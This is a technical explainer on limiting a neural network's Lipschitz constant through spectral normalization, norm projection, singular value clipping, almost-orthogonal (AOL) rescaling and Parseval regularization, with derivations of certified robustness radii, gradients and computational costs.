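# Spectral normalization, weight rescaling and Parseval regularization: limiting a neural network's sensitivity by capping or penalizing layer norms

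## What does limiting a layer's operator norm achieve?

Spectral normalization, weight rescaling and Parseval regularization make neural networks less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, most of which multiply the signal by a matrix of learned numbers called weights. Each technique caps or penalizes the amount by which such a matrix can stretch the signal. Researchers use these techniques to stabilize the training of image generators and to build classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer. The second use is more demanding because the guarantee is valid only if the limit on stretching actually holds.

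The concern behind limiting operator norms dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimization to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would change its label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberately chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Because a network can withstand large random changes but fail on tiny ones in particular directions, any useful measure of sensitivity has to be based on the worst direction.

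### Lipschitz constants and singular values

The Lipschitz constant of a function is such a measure. It is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs, or in symbols the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair x, x′.

Distance here is Euclidean: the square root of the summed squared differences, taken over all the pixel values of an image.

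For a linear layer, which computes Wx + b, the constant depends only on the matrix W, because b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Take the matrix with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25). It sends the input (1, 1) to (2, 2), which is twice as long, and the input (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), which is half as long. These two perpendicular directions are the principal input directions of the matrix, and the factors 2 and 0.5 are its singular values. The matrix scales inputs in any other direction by a factor between 0.5 and 2. For example, it sends (1, 0) to (1.25, 0.75), whose length is about 1.46. The largest singular value, here 2, is the operator norm (or spectral norm) of the matrix, and it is the Lipschitz constant of the layer. Convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, are also linear maps, so they have singular values too.

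There are two obvious ways to bring this layer's constant down to 1. The first is to divide the whole matrix by 2, which leaves singular values of 1 and 0.25. This gives a capped layer, whose largest singular value is at or below a limit and whose others can be smaller. The second is to set both singular values to 1, which turns this particular matrix into the identity. This gives an orthogonal layer, a linear layer whose singular values all equal 1. A square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves every distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also covers matrices that are not square. An orthogonal layer can still preserve every distance if it has more outputs than inputs. If it has fewer, it has to map some directions to zero, though its Lipschitz constant is still 1.

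Orthogonal layers, the natural alternative to layers with capped norms, are no longer limited to small models. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of one to two billion parameters built on orthogonal matrices.

### From one layer to the whole network

What makes layer norms worth limiting is that they control the network as a whole. The product bound states that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its layers. For a layer f followed by a layer g, the proof takes two lines, each of which applies the definition once:

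‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(g)·‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

≤ Lip(g)·Lip(f)·‖x − x′‖.

Each further layer contributes one more factor in the same way.

The activation functions between the matrices, which are simple nonlinear steps, also count as layers, but most of them don't raise the bound. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can bring two numbers closer together but never push them further apart, so its constant is 1. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, also has a constant of 1. Luo and colleagues give 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. With activations like these, the product of the matrices' operator norms is a valid bound by itself.

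Some popular components are not limited to a Lipschitz constant of 1. Luo and colleagues put the constant of the GELU activation at about 1.13 and that of Swish at about 1.1. Twenty GELU steps would multiply the bound by more than eleven. A skip connection, which adds a block's input back to its output, gives a constant of up to one plus that of the block, so the bound can be 2 even when the block's own constant is capped at 1. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, replaced the sum with a weighted average for this reason. Standard dot-product attention, the core of transformer models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so the argument does not cover ordinary transformers.

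Because the layers' bounds multiply, moderate bounds on individual layers can also produce a useless bound on the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. If each had been 1, the product would have been 1 however many layers were added. The basic effect of limiting operator norms is to stop the bound on the whole network from growing with depth.

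Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out damaging small changes to the input, but a large bound does not show that such changes exist, since it is only an upper limit. They suggested penalizing the layer bounds during training but did not try it.

### From a bound to a certified radius

To guarantee that a small change to the input won't change a classifier's answer, we need its margin as well as its Lipschitz constant. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, so the answer can change only if the margin falls to zero.

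Suppose L is a known bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, and someone changes the input by a distance d. The list of scores then moves by a distance of at most L·d. The worst case for the winner is that all of this movement goes into two scores, half of the damage coming from a fall in the winning score and half from a rise in a rival's. Two equal and opposite moves of size a amount to a Euclidean distance of √2·a, so a is at most L·d/√2, and the gap closes by at most 2a = √2·L·d. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as d is smaller than

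margin / (√2·L).

This is the certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this guarantee in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network.

If the margin is 0.6 and L is 1, the certified radius is 0.42. If the smallest proven bound on L is 10, the same margin certifies a radius of only 0.042, even if the true constant is 1, because the radius is calculated from the proven bound.

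On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, the standard test radius is 36/255, or about 0.141 with pixel values between 0 and 1. It comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose it to match the volume of the region in which every pixel value may move by up to 2/255. This is a small change, enough to move one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each. A margin of about 0.2 is enough to meet this requirement when L = 1, but with a bound like AlexNet's, the margin would have to be around 158,000.

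A large margin alone does not make a network robust. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-56, a standard image network, classified one image with a margin of 10.2, yet a change of about 0.07 to the image was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. The example covers only one image, so it does not show how often this happens.

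A small Lipschitz constant L does little to help if the margins are small too. A network that gives every class the same score has a Lipschitz constant of zero but cannot tell the classes apart. The certified radius has the margin in its numerator and L in its denominator. Limiting the layer norms bounds L, and training then has to produce large margins within that limit.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' results for a small convolutional network show how much training can matter. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, although their attack needed a median change of 0.97 to fool the network. The certificate was valid but about eighty times too pessimistic. They then trained the network with √2·c·L added to the score of every wrong class, so that the right class had to win by enough to certify a radius of c. The median certified radius rose to 1.02. Their method penalizes a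 large L relative to the margin without capping any layer, so the improvement is evidence for training on the ratio of the two, not for capping.

### Certified robust accuracy

Papers in this field mostly report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. The measure includes correctness because a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can also be stable.

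The figure is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which no change within the radius alters the answer. Some inputs meet both conditions without earning a certificate, because L is an overestimate or because the worst case in the derivation never occurs near them. Settling each case exactly is possible in principle, but Brau and colleagues note that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it impractical for networks of an interesting size.

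Accuracy under attack errs in the other direction, since it can be too high but never too low. The tester searches for damaging changes to each input and counts the correctly classified inputs on which the search fails, but a better search might have succeeded on some of them. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that Athalye and others showed many defenses accepted at a major 2018 conference to be inadequate, soon after the acceptances were announced.

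Suppose a network classifies 80% of the test images correctly, is certified robust at radius 0.141 on 60%, and withstands an attack of that size on 70%. Its true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. A stronger attack could lower the upper limit, but the lower limit holds as long as the bound on L is correct.

### Two senses of "soft"

A constraint on a layer can be softer than orthogonality in two unrelated senses, which are easily confused. It can restrict less, by limiting only the largest singular value and leaving the rest free. It can also be enforced less strictly, through a penalty added to the training loss. The penalty discourages large norms, but training may still produce them if the gain in accuracy is big enough. A hard constraint, by contrast, keeps the norm within its limit at every training step.

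Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018, *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*). If the estimate is right, the largest singular value becomes exactly one, and the others are scaled by the same factor without being pushed towards any particular value.

Parseval regularization aims to make all of a weight matrix's singular values equal one, but it enforces this strict target softly. Cisse and colleagues make one small correction after each training update, which leaves the matrix only approximately orthogonal. Repeating the correction until the matrix was orthogonal would have taken too much computation.

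Yoshida and Miyato proposed a penalty in 2017 on only the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. It discourages a large norm but doesn't set the norm to a chosen value. Miyato and colleagues stress this difference from their own method, spectral normalization.

| | Hard constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits only the largest singular value** | Spectral normalization | Spectral-norm penalty |
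| **Aims to set all singular values to one** | Orthogonal layers | Parseval regularization |

Only the methods in the left-hand column can guarantee a bound before training. With a penalty, one has to measure the layer norms after training and multiply them to get the bound.

Capping a layer's operator norm at one is less restrictive than requiring its weight matrix to be orthogonal. Every orthogonal matrix has an operator norm of one, so a network of capped layers can in principle compute everything that the same network with orthogonal layers can, and more. Miyato and colleagues saw this freedom as an advantage, arguing that forcing all the singular values to one destroys the information carried by their relative sizes. Hu and colleagues gave more importance to the bound. The product of the layer norms can be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, and orthogonal matrices allow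 the bound to be tight. On this view, a capped network may be less sensitive than its certificate can show, and the freedom that Miyato and colleagues valued results in a smaller certified radius.

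## How do spectral normalization and other rescaling methods work?

Dividing a layer's weight matrix by its operator norm caps that norm at 1, but the division has to be part of training, so that the optimizer adjusts the weights to classify well under the cap. In a ReLU network without biases (the constants b that layers add), dividing only after training rescales all the scores and leaves every certified radius unchanged. More generally, Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, report that dividing after training works poorly because it shrinks the range of the outputs by the product of all the factors.

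Several methods do this. They differ mostly in what happens to the singular values that were never too large in the first place.

### Power iteration

Dividing by the operator norm requires knowing it. A singular value decomposition gives all the singular values and principal directions of a matrix, but it costs too much to repeat at every training step. Miyato and colleagues estimate only the largest singular value, by power iteration. Each layer keeps a vector u of length 1, which starts out random. One round of the method computes

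v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖

u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

and takes σ̂ = uᵀWv as the estimate of the norm. Only u has to be stored between rounds, since v follows from it.

This works because multiplying by W and then by Wᵀ scales each principal input direction by the square of its singular value. The vector v is a mixture of those directions. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values, each round raises the share of the top direction relative to the second by a factor of (σ₁/σ₂)². For example, the matrix with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25) has singular values 2 and 0.5. Starting from u = (1, 0), the estimate of σ₁ is 1.944 after one round and 1.9998 after two. Convergence is much slower when the top two singular values are close together. If σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, each round raises the top direction's relative share by only 2%.

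The estimate is never too high, because no pair of unit vectors can make uᵀWv larger than the largest singular value. If the iteration has not converged, the method divides W by too small a number, and the norm ends up slightly above its limit.

A single training step changes W only a little, so Miyato and colleagues start each round of power iteration from the u of the previous step. They found that one round per step was enough in their experiments, which avoids the heavy computation of running many rounds at every step.

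The method also works on convolutions without writing out their very large matrices. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) replace multiplication by W with the convolution itself and multiplication by Wᵀ with the transposed convolution, which deep learning software already uses to send gradients backwards.

### Spectral normalization

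With the estimate available, spectral normalization is short. At every training step, for every layer:

1. Run one round of power iteration on W, starting from the stored u.
2. Compute W̄ = W/σ̂.
3. Run the network with W̄ in place of W and compute the loss.
4. Update W by gradient descent, taking the division into account.

Each layer has two matrices. The optimizer updates W, which can grow without limit, but the network multiplies its signal only by W̄. Multiplying W̄ by λ changes the limit from 1 to λ. Miyato and colleagues also describe a version in which each layer learns its own multiplier. The bound on the network is then the product of these multipliers, so it is not fixed in advance.

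Taking the division into account changes the gradient in an interesting way. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to W̄, and ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. Suppose W changes by a small amount dW. By the quotient rule,

dW̄ = dW/σ − W·dσ/σ².

The change in the norm is dσ = uᵀ(dW)v = ⟨uvᵀ, dW⟩. In principle u and v move as well, but they already maximize uᵀWv among unit vectors, so a small movement of theirs has no first-order effect. The change in the loss is then

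⟨G, dW̄⟩ = (1/σ)·⟨G, dW⟩ − (1/σ)·⟨G, W̄⟩·⟨uvᵀ, dW⟩,

from which one can read off the gradient with respect to W:

(1/σ)·(G − ⟨G, W̄⟩·uvᵀ).

Without the subtracted term, this would be the ordinary gradient divided by σ. The matrix uvᵀ maps the top input direction to the top output direction, so the subtracted term affects only the largest singular value. Its coefficient ⟨G, W̄⟩ measures how the loss would change if W̄ were scaled up.

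An example makes the effect easier to see. Let W = diag(2, 0.5), the matrix with 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that W̄ = diag(1, 0.25). Suppose the loss would fall by one unit for every unit added to either diagonal entry of W̄, which makes G = diag(−1, −1). Then ⟨G, W̄⟩ = −1.25, and the gradient with respect to W is

½·(diag(−1, −1) + 1.25·diag(1, 0)) = diag(0.125, −0.5).

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first entry of W and raises the second. An ordinary gradient would have raised both, but raising the first can't increase the top singular value of W̄, because the division keeps it at 1. W̄ can only get larger if the smaller singular value rises relative to the top one, which is the change the corrected gradient produces.

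Miyato and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on the top singular direction whose strength adapts to the data, and argue that it stops a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction. (Their coefficient is positive where the one here is negative because they derive it for a network that maximizes its objective.) But the effect depends on the sign of ⟨G, W̄⟩. When shrinking W̄ would reduce the loss, ⟨G, W̄⟩ is positive, and the term pushes the top singular value of W up during gradient descent. The gradient is zero when G is a multiple of uvᵀ, because the loss could then be reduced only by changing the singular value that the division holds fixed.

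The corrected gradient is also always perpendicular to W (in the example, 2·0.125 + 0.5·(−0.5) = 0), because doubling W leaves W̄ and the loss unchanged. By Pythagoras, each plain gradient step therefore makes W a little longer. The factor 1/σ makes these steps smaller as W grows, so the effective learning rate declines by itself. Gouk and colleagues mention an earlier finding that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, has no regularizing benefit when combined with two other normalization methods but does alter the effective learning rate. The same reasoning applies to spectral normalization, since shrinking W cannot make W̄ smaller.

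According to the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024), implementations usually do not differentiate through the power iteration. Once u and v have converged, this does not change the gradient, for the reason given in the derivation. But treating the whole estimate σ̂ as a constant would drop the subtracted term, and the optimizer would keep making updates aimed at raising a singular value that cannot rise.

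### Dividing only when the limit is exceeded

Spectral normalization always divides, so it also enlarges matrices that were already small. It turns diag(0.5, 0.25) into diag(1, 0.5). Gouk and colleagues leave such a matrix alone. After each ordinary gradient update, they replace every weight matrix by

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ),

where λ is the limit. If the norm is at most λ, the denominator is 1 and nothing happens. If the norm is larger, the matrix shrinks until its norm equals λ. This is a projection, a step that moves a point outside the allowed set back into it. There is only one matrix per layer, which the projection overwrites, and the gradient is the plain one.

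A network with d such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ^d, provided that its other layers do not stretch distances. Because of the exponent, small changes in λ can change the bound greatly. For ten layers, the bound is 1 when λ = 1, about 58 when λ = 1.5, and 1,024 when λ = 2. Gouk and colleagues could accept a large bound because they tuned λ for accuracy on unseen data, not for certificates.

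Layers that learn their own scale must also be constrained. Batch normalization, for example, divides each feature by its standard deviation and then multiplies it by a learned factor, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute ratio of a learned factor to the corresponding standard deviation. Gouk and colleagues therefore apply the projection to the learned factors, using a running average of the variance.

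### Clipping the singular values

Both kinds of division shrink the whole matrix even when only one singular value is too large. Clipping reduces only the singular values above a cap λ. It computes the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values, replaces each singular value σᵢ with min(σᵢ, λ), and multiplies the three matrices back together.

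For diag(4, 1, 0.5) and a limit of 1, rescaling gives diag(1, 0.25, 0.125) and clipping gives diag(1, 1, 0.5). Gouk and colleagues describe their projection as a move to the closest allowed matrix, and this is true if the operator norm of the difference measures closeness. Any allowed matrix B satisfies

‖W − B‖ ≥ ‖W‖ − ‖B‖ ≥ σ₁ − λ,

which is 3 in the example. Rescaling changes the singular values by 3, 0.75 and 0.375, and clipping changes them by 3, 0 and 0. The largest change is 3 either way, so both results are nearest points, and the operator norm gives no reason to prefer one.

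The Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the entries, does distinguish them. The Frobenius distance from diag(4, 1, 0.5) is 3.11 for the rescaled matrix and 3 for the clipped one. Clipping is in fact the only nearest point in this sense, and the proof is short. Multiplying by orthogonal matrices doesn't change a Frobenius norm, so the distance from W to B equals the distance from Σ to C = UᵀBV. Since C has the same operator norm as B, none of its diagonal entries Cᵢᵢ can exceed λ. Counting only the diagonal entries,

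‖Σ − C‖² ≥ Σᵢ (σᵢ − Cᵢᵢ)² ≥ Σᵢ max(0, σᵢ − λ)²

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and Σᵢ is the sum over i. Equality holds only if the off-diagonal entries of C are all zero and each diagonal entry is the smaller of σᵢ and λ, which is σᵢ clipped at λ.

The Frobenius norm matters because it is the Euclidean distance between matrices treated as lists of numbers, and a gradient step moves in the direction of steepest descent in that distance. A projection based on a different distance can undo the step's progress. Suppose the current matrix is diag(1, 0.9), the limit is 1, and the loss falls by 1 for each unit added to the first entry and by 0.3 for each unit added to the second. The best allowed matrix is diag(1, 1). A gradient step of size 0.1 leads to diag(1.1, 0.93). Clipping this gives diag(1, 0.93), and a few more steps reach diag(1, 1). Rescaling it gives diag(1, 0.845), which has a higher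 loss than the starting point, and further steps reduce the second entry until it settles at 0.3. Spectral normalization also rescales, but it ends up around diag(1, 1) because its gradient includes the effect of the division. The damage need not be this bad in a real network, where gradients change from step to step, but dividing by the norm after the update can give a different result from dividing inside the network.

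Miyato and colleagues point out that clipping has the drawback of needing the full singular value decomposition. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with odd polynomials. The product WWᵀW equals UΣ³Vᵀ, so it cubes every singular value without requiring the decomposition. The paper's "soft cap" applies x − αx³ to the singular values and then x + αx³ to the result, where α sets the strength. This shrinks large singular values noticeably at each step and barely changes small ones. With α = 0.1, for example, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while 0.5 falls only to 0.499.

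Each soft cap only has to cancel the growth from one update, and does not bring an arbitrary matrix within the limit. Cancelling that growth requires knowing how large the update can be, so Newhouse and colleagues pair the cap with Muon, an optimizer that makes each update approximately orthogonal and so bounds its operator norm. They prove that if the matrix is within the limit before the update, some value of α keeps it there afterwards.

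They also tried the "spectral hammer", which needs less compute. It uses power iteration to find the largest singular value and sets it to the limit. With a limit of 1, this gives the same result as clipping on diag(4, 1, 0.5). But it turns diag(4, 3, 0.5) into diag(1, 3, 0.5), whose norm is still 3, so it doesn't guarantee that the norm stays within the limit when several singular values rise at once.

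The soft cap has a theoretical advantage because it spares the small singular values, but the benefit in practice has been small, at least when measured by loss rather than certified accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues compared the loss each method reached at a given Lipschitz bound in 2,400 training runs on small image and text models. With the Muon optimizer, the soft cap did about as well as spectral normalization or slightly better.

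### Almost-orthogonal rescaling

Power iteration can underestimate the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, is never smaller than the spectral norm and needs no iteration, but it is a poor choice of divisor because it shrinks some matrices much more than others. A 100 × 100 orthogonal matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10, so dividing by it reduces every singular value to 0.1, whereas a matrix with a single nonzero singular value ends up with that value at 1. Miyato and colleagues object to this kind of normalization because it favors layers that use only a few directions of their input.

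Prach and Lampert found a bound with the opposite preference. Their method, AOL (for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz), starts from an unconstrained matrix P and forms PᵀP, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of columns i and j of P. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the absolute row sums of this product:

Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(PᵀP)ᵢⱼ|.

The layer then uses the weight matrix

W = P·D^(−1/2),

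which means that it divides column i of P by the square root of Dᵢᵢ. (A column of zeros stays zero.) If the columns of P are perpendicular to each other, Dᵢᵢ is just the squared length of column i, and W has perpendicular columns of length 1. The more a column overlaps with the others, the more the method shrinks it.

To prove that W has an operator norm of at most 1, take any vector v of length 1, and write M for PᵀP and w for D^(−1/2)v. Then

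‖Wv‖² = wᵀMw ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|·|wᵢ|·|wⱼ|

≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|·(wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2

= Σᵢ Dᵢᵢ·wᵢ² = Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1.

The second line holds because 2ab ≤ a² + b². The third holds because M is symmetric, so the two halves of the sum are equal, and because wᵢ² = vᵢ²/Dᵢᵢ. (If P has a column of zeros, the corresponding wᵢ is zero and the last sum can only be smaller.) The argument doesn't rely on convergence, so the guarantee holds at every training step, apart from rounding errors.

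The matrix P with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has singular values 1.618 and 0.618. The product PᵀP has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so its row sums are 2 and 3. AOL divides the first column of P by √2 and the second by √3, which gives singular values of 1 and 0.41. Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by 1.618, which gives 1 and 0.38. Clipping the singular values at 1 would leave 1 and 0.62.

AOL reaches a norm of exactly 1 here even though the columns are not perpendicular, and it does so for any two nonzero columns. With three or more, AOL still guarantees a norm of at most 1 but can shrink the layer more than necessary. For example, if three columns of length 1 lie in a plane at angles of 120° to each other, each row sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Both singular values of P are 1.22, and AOL reduces them to 0.87, while spectral normalization would reduce them only to 1.

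AOL can lower some of a matrix's singular values while raising others, unlike clipping or dividing by one number. It turns diag(4, 1, 0.5) into the identity because the columns are already perpendicular and only need rescaling. But the result depends on more than the singular values. AOL also turns diag(2, 0.5) into the identity, but the matrix W with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), which has the same singular values as diag(2, 0.5), ends up with singular values 1 and 0.25, just as under spectral normalization. The absolute values in each row of WᵀW sum to 4, so AOL divides both columns of W by 2.

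The exponent is easy to get wrong, partly because notations differ. Prach and Lampert include the power −1/2 in their definition of D and write W = PD. An exponent of −1 on the row sums would not give a bound. For example, the 1 × 1 matrix P = 0.1 has a row sum of 0.01, so the rescaled matrix would be 10. The exponent −1 is correct in SLL, a related layer that Brau and colleagues list next to AOL. SLL computes x − 2PD^(−1)·ReLU(Pᵀx + b), which uses P twice, and each use accounts for a power of −1/2.

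For a convolution, the dot products between columns become a convolution of the filter with itself, and the method needs one scaling factor per input channel (one of the stacked 2D arrays that make up the input). The factors depend only on the filter, so they are the same for any image size.

The layers are called "almost-orthogonal" because they tend to be close to orthogonal after training, although the rescaling does not require it. Prach and Lampert argue that a matrix with overlapping columns has a smaller range of outputs after rescaling, so it cannot reach margins as large as an orthogonal one, and the optimizer moves away from it. After training, they computed WᵀW, which is the identity for an orthogonal layer, for one 3 × 3 convolution. Most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most others close to 0. This fits their explanation, but they had initialized such layers as the identity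 map, which is already orthogonal, so training may only have preserved the orthogonality.

*Turbo-Muon* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that AOL rescaling itself moves matrices towards orthogonality, because training had not shaped the matrices in its test to suit AOL. The paper examines the routine that the Muon optimizer uses to make its updates approximately orthogonal. This routine normally starts by dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm, which doesn't change the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. Starting with AOL instead reduced the average error after five rounds from 0.17 to 0.06. The improvement was largest for big random matrices, whose columns tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway.

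### What the methods cost

A dense layer with an n × n matrix and a batch of b training examples ordinarily needs about 3bn² multiplications per training step, with bn² each for the forward pass, sending the gradient back to the previous layer and computing the gradient of the weights. The table compares the extra work with this figure for n = 1,024 and b = 256.

| Method | Extra multiplications per step | Share of the layer's own work |
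|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization, one round | a few times n² | under 1% |
| Gouk projection, one round | about 3n² | under 1% |
| AOL, including its gradient | about 2n³ | about 270% |
| Soft cap | about 4n³ | about 530% |
| Clipping by full decomposition | a large multiple of n³ | far more |

These counts are only a rough guide, because graphics processors run large matrix products much more efficiently than other operations. This favors AOL and the soft cap over the full decomposition. The measured overhead of spectral normalization is also larger than the table suggests. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues found that it took 10% to 20% more time than weight normalization, a simpler method that only fixes the length of each row. The overhead nearly disappeared on the larger images of the STL-10 dataset, because the convolutions require more computation on larger images while power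 iteration on the filter matrices requires the same amount.

AOL looks much more efficient for convolutions than for dense layers. For a convolution with c channels, k × k filters and s × s images, Prach, Brau and colleagues estimate that AOL takes about c³k⁴ multiplications, while running the convolution on a batch of b images takes bs²c²k². In an early layer with 64 channels, 3 × 3 filters and 32 × 32 images, AOL adds about 0.2% to the convolution's multiplications. In a late layer with 512 channels and 4 × 4 images, it takes about as many multiplications as the convolution.

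Their timings show the same pattern. They counted how many passes through the CIFAR training data each method could complete in two hours on one A100 graphics processor. They did not time spectral normalization, but they included CPL, a layer that relies on power iteration and runs two convolutions. With about 1.6 million parameters, the count was 837 for AOL and 836 for CPL. With 100 million parameters, and therefore many more channels, it was 83 for AOL and 194 for CPL. Cayley layers, a way of building orthogonal convolutions, were much slower, with 356 passes at the small size and 17 at the large one.

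This extra computation need not continue after training, because the constrained matrix no longer changes. One can compute it once and store it, and the layer then runs as fast as an ordinary one. The Gouk projection and clipping already store the constrained weights. With spectral normalization, it makes sense to run many more rounds of power iteration before storing the result, since this is done only once. Some constrained layers don't allow this. Brau and colleagues note that SOC, another orthogonal convolution, has to evaluate a truncated series on each new input, so it remains slower in use.

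## How do penalties such as Parseval regularization work?

Unlike rescaling and clipping, a penalty only discourages large norms. Its effect depends on which singular values it acts on and how strongly.

### Penalizing the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, proposed adding

(λ/2)·Σ σ₁²

to the loss, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix, the sum runs over the layers and λ sets the strength.

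As in the derivation for spectral normalization, a small change dW in the weights changes σ₁ by uᵀ(dW)v, where v and u are the top input and output directions. The gradient of σ₁²/2 is therefore σ₁uvᵀ. A gradient step with learning rate η subtracts ηλσ₁uvᵀ from the matrix, which multiplies σ₁ by 1 − ηλ and leaves the other singular values unchanged. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared singular values, so it shrinks them all by the same factor. With ηλ = 0.1, the spectral-norm penalty turns diag(2, 0.5) into diag(1.8, 0.5), while weight decay of the same strength gives diag(1.8, 0.45). Yoshida and Miyato preferred the spectral-norm penalty's result because a layer that shrinks its input in every direction may lose important information.

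The norm's final value depends on the classification loss. Suppose this loss would fall by g for every unit added to the norm σ₁. The norm stops growing once the slope of the penalty, λσ₁, equals g, so it settles at g/λ. With λ = 0.01, the value in Yoshida and Miyato's experiments, g = 0.05 would lead to a norm of 5.

If σ₁ falls to the level of the second-largest singular value, the penalty shrinks whichever of the two is larger at the moment, so both decrease together and the top of the spectrum flattens. Yoshida and Miyato plotted the singular values of a DenseNet, an image network with many skip connections, trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Training with the penalty produced a flat spectrum, while weight decay made the singular values smaller but left them very uneven.

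For a convolution, Yoshida and Miyato arrange the filters as a matrix with one row per output channel and penalize the norm of that matrix. This norm takes little compute, but Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the norm of the convolution itself is between 1 and √n times as large, where n is the number of overlapping patches that can contain the same input value. For a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, n is 9, so the convolution's norm can be up to three times the penalized one.

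Yoshida and Miyato aimed to improve accuracy on new images, and they tested their penalty on four combinations of network and dataset. With batches of 4,096 images, it gave the best test accuracy in all four. With batches of 64, it was best in two and weight decay was best in the other two. They ran no attacks and computed no certified radii, so these results are not evidence of robustness.

### The Parseval penalty

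In the same year, Cisse and colleagues chose a stricter target. A Parseval tight frame, which gives their networks their name, extends the idea of an orthogonal matrix to matrices that are not square. Their penalty for each layer is

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. For a square matrix, this equals (β/2)·Σ(σᵢ² − 1)², which is zero only if every singular value is 1. A matrix with more columns than rows can never reach zero, because it has to map some input directions to zero. But those directions only add a constant to the penalty, so they don't affect its gradient.

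That gradient is 2β(WWᵀ − I)W. Cisse and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which amounts to choosing a different β. One step of descent is then

W ← W − β(WWᵀ − I)W = (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The product WWᵀW cubes every singular value and keeps the singular directions, as it does in the soft cap. Each singular value therefore moves independently of the others:

σ → σ + βσ(1 − σ²).

The correction moves each layer's singular values toward 1. At every training step, the method makes an ordinary gradient update on the classification loss, then applies the correction once to each hidden layer.

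The correction takes a lot of computation for a large dense layer. With 2,048 inputs and outputs, the two matrix products take about 17 billion multiplications. Cisse and colleagues therefore pick a random subset of the rows and correct only those, as if they formed a smaller matrix. The number of multiplications is proportional to the square of the number of rows, so using 30% of the rows, as they did, takes 9% as many multiplications. However, the correction pushes two given rows towards being perpendicular only when both are in the sample, which happens about once in eleven steps. Convolutions have small filter matrices, so the correction can use all their rows.

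Convolutions need an additional factor because their patches overlap. A one-dimensional filter of width 2k + 1 reads each input value up to 2k + 1 times, which can increase the signal's norm by a factor of up to √(2k + 1), so Cisse and colleagues divide the layer's output by that number. A 3 × 3 filter reads each value up to nine times, so by the same reasoning its output is divided by 3. If the filter matrix has exactly perpendicular rows of length 1, the layer's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1, but the layer can shrink its input a lot. For example, 3 × 3 filters that hold an orthogonal matrix at the center and zeros elsewhere already preserve every signal's norm, so the division reduces that norm to a third.

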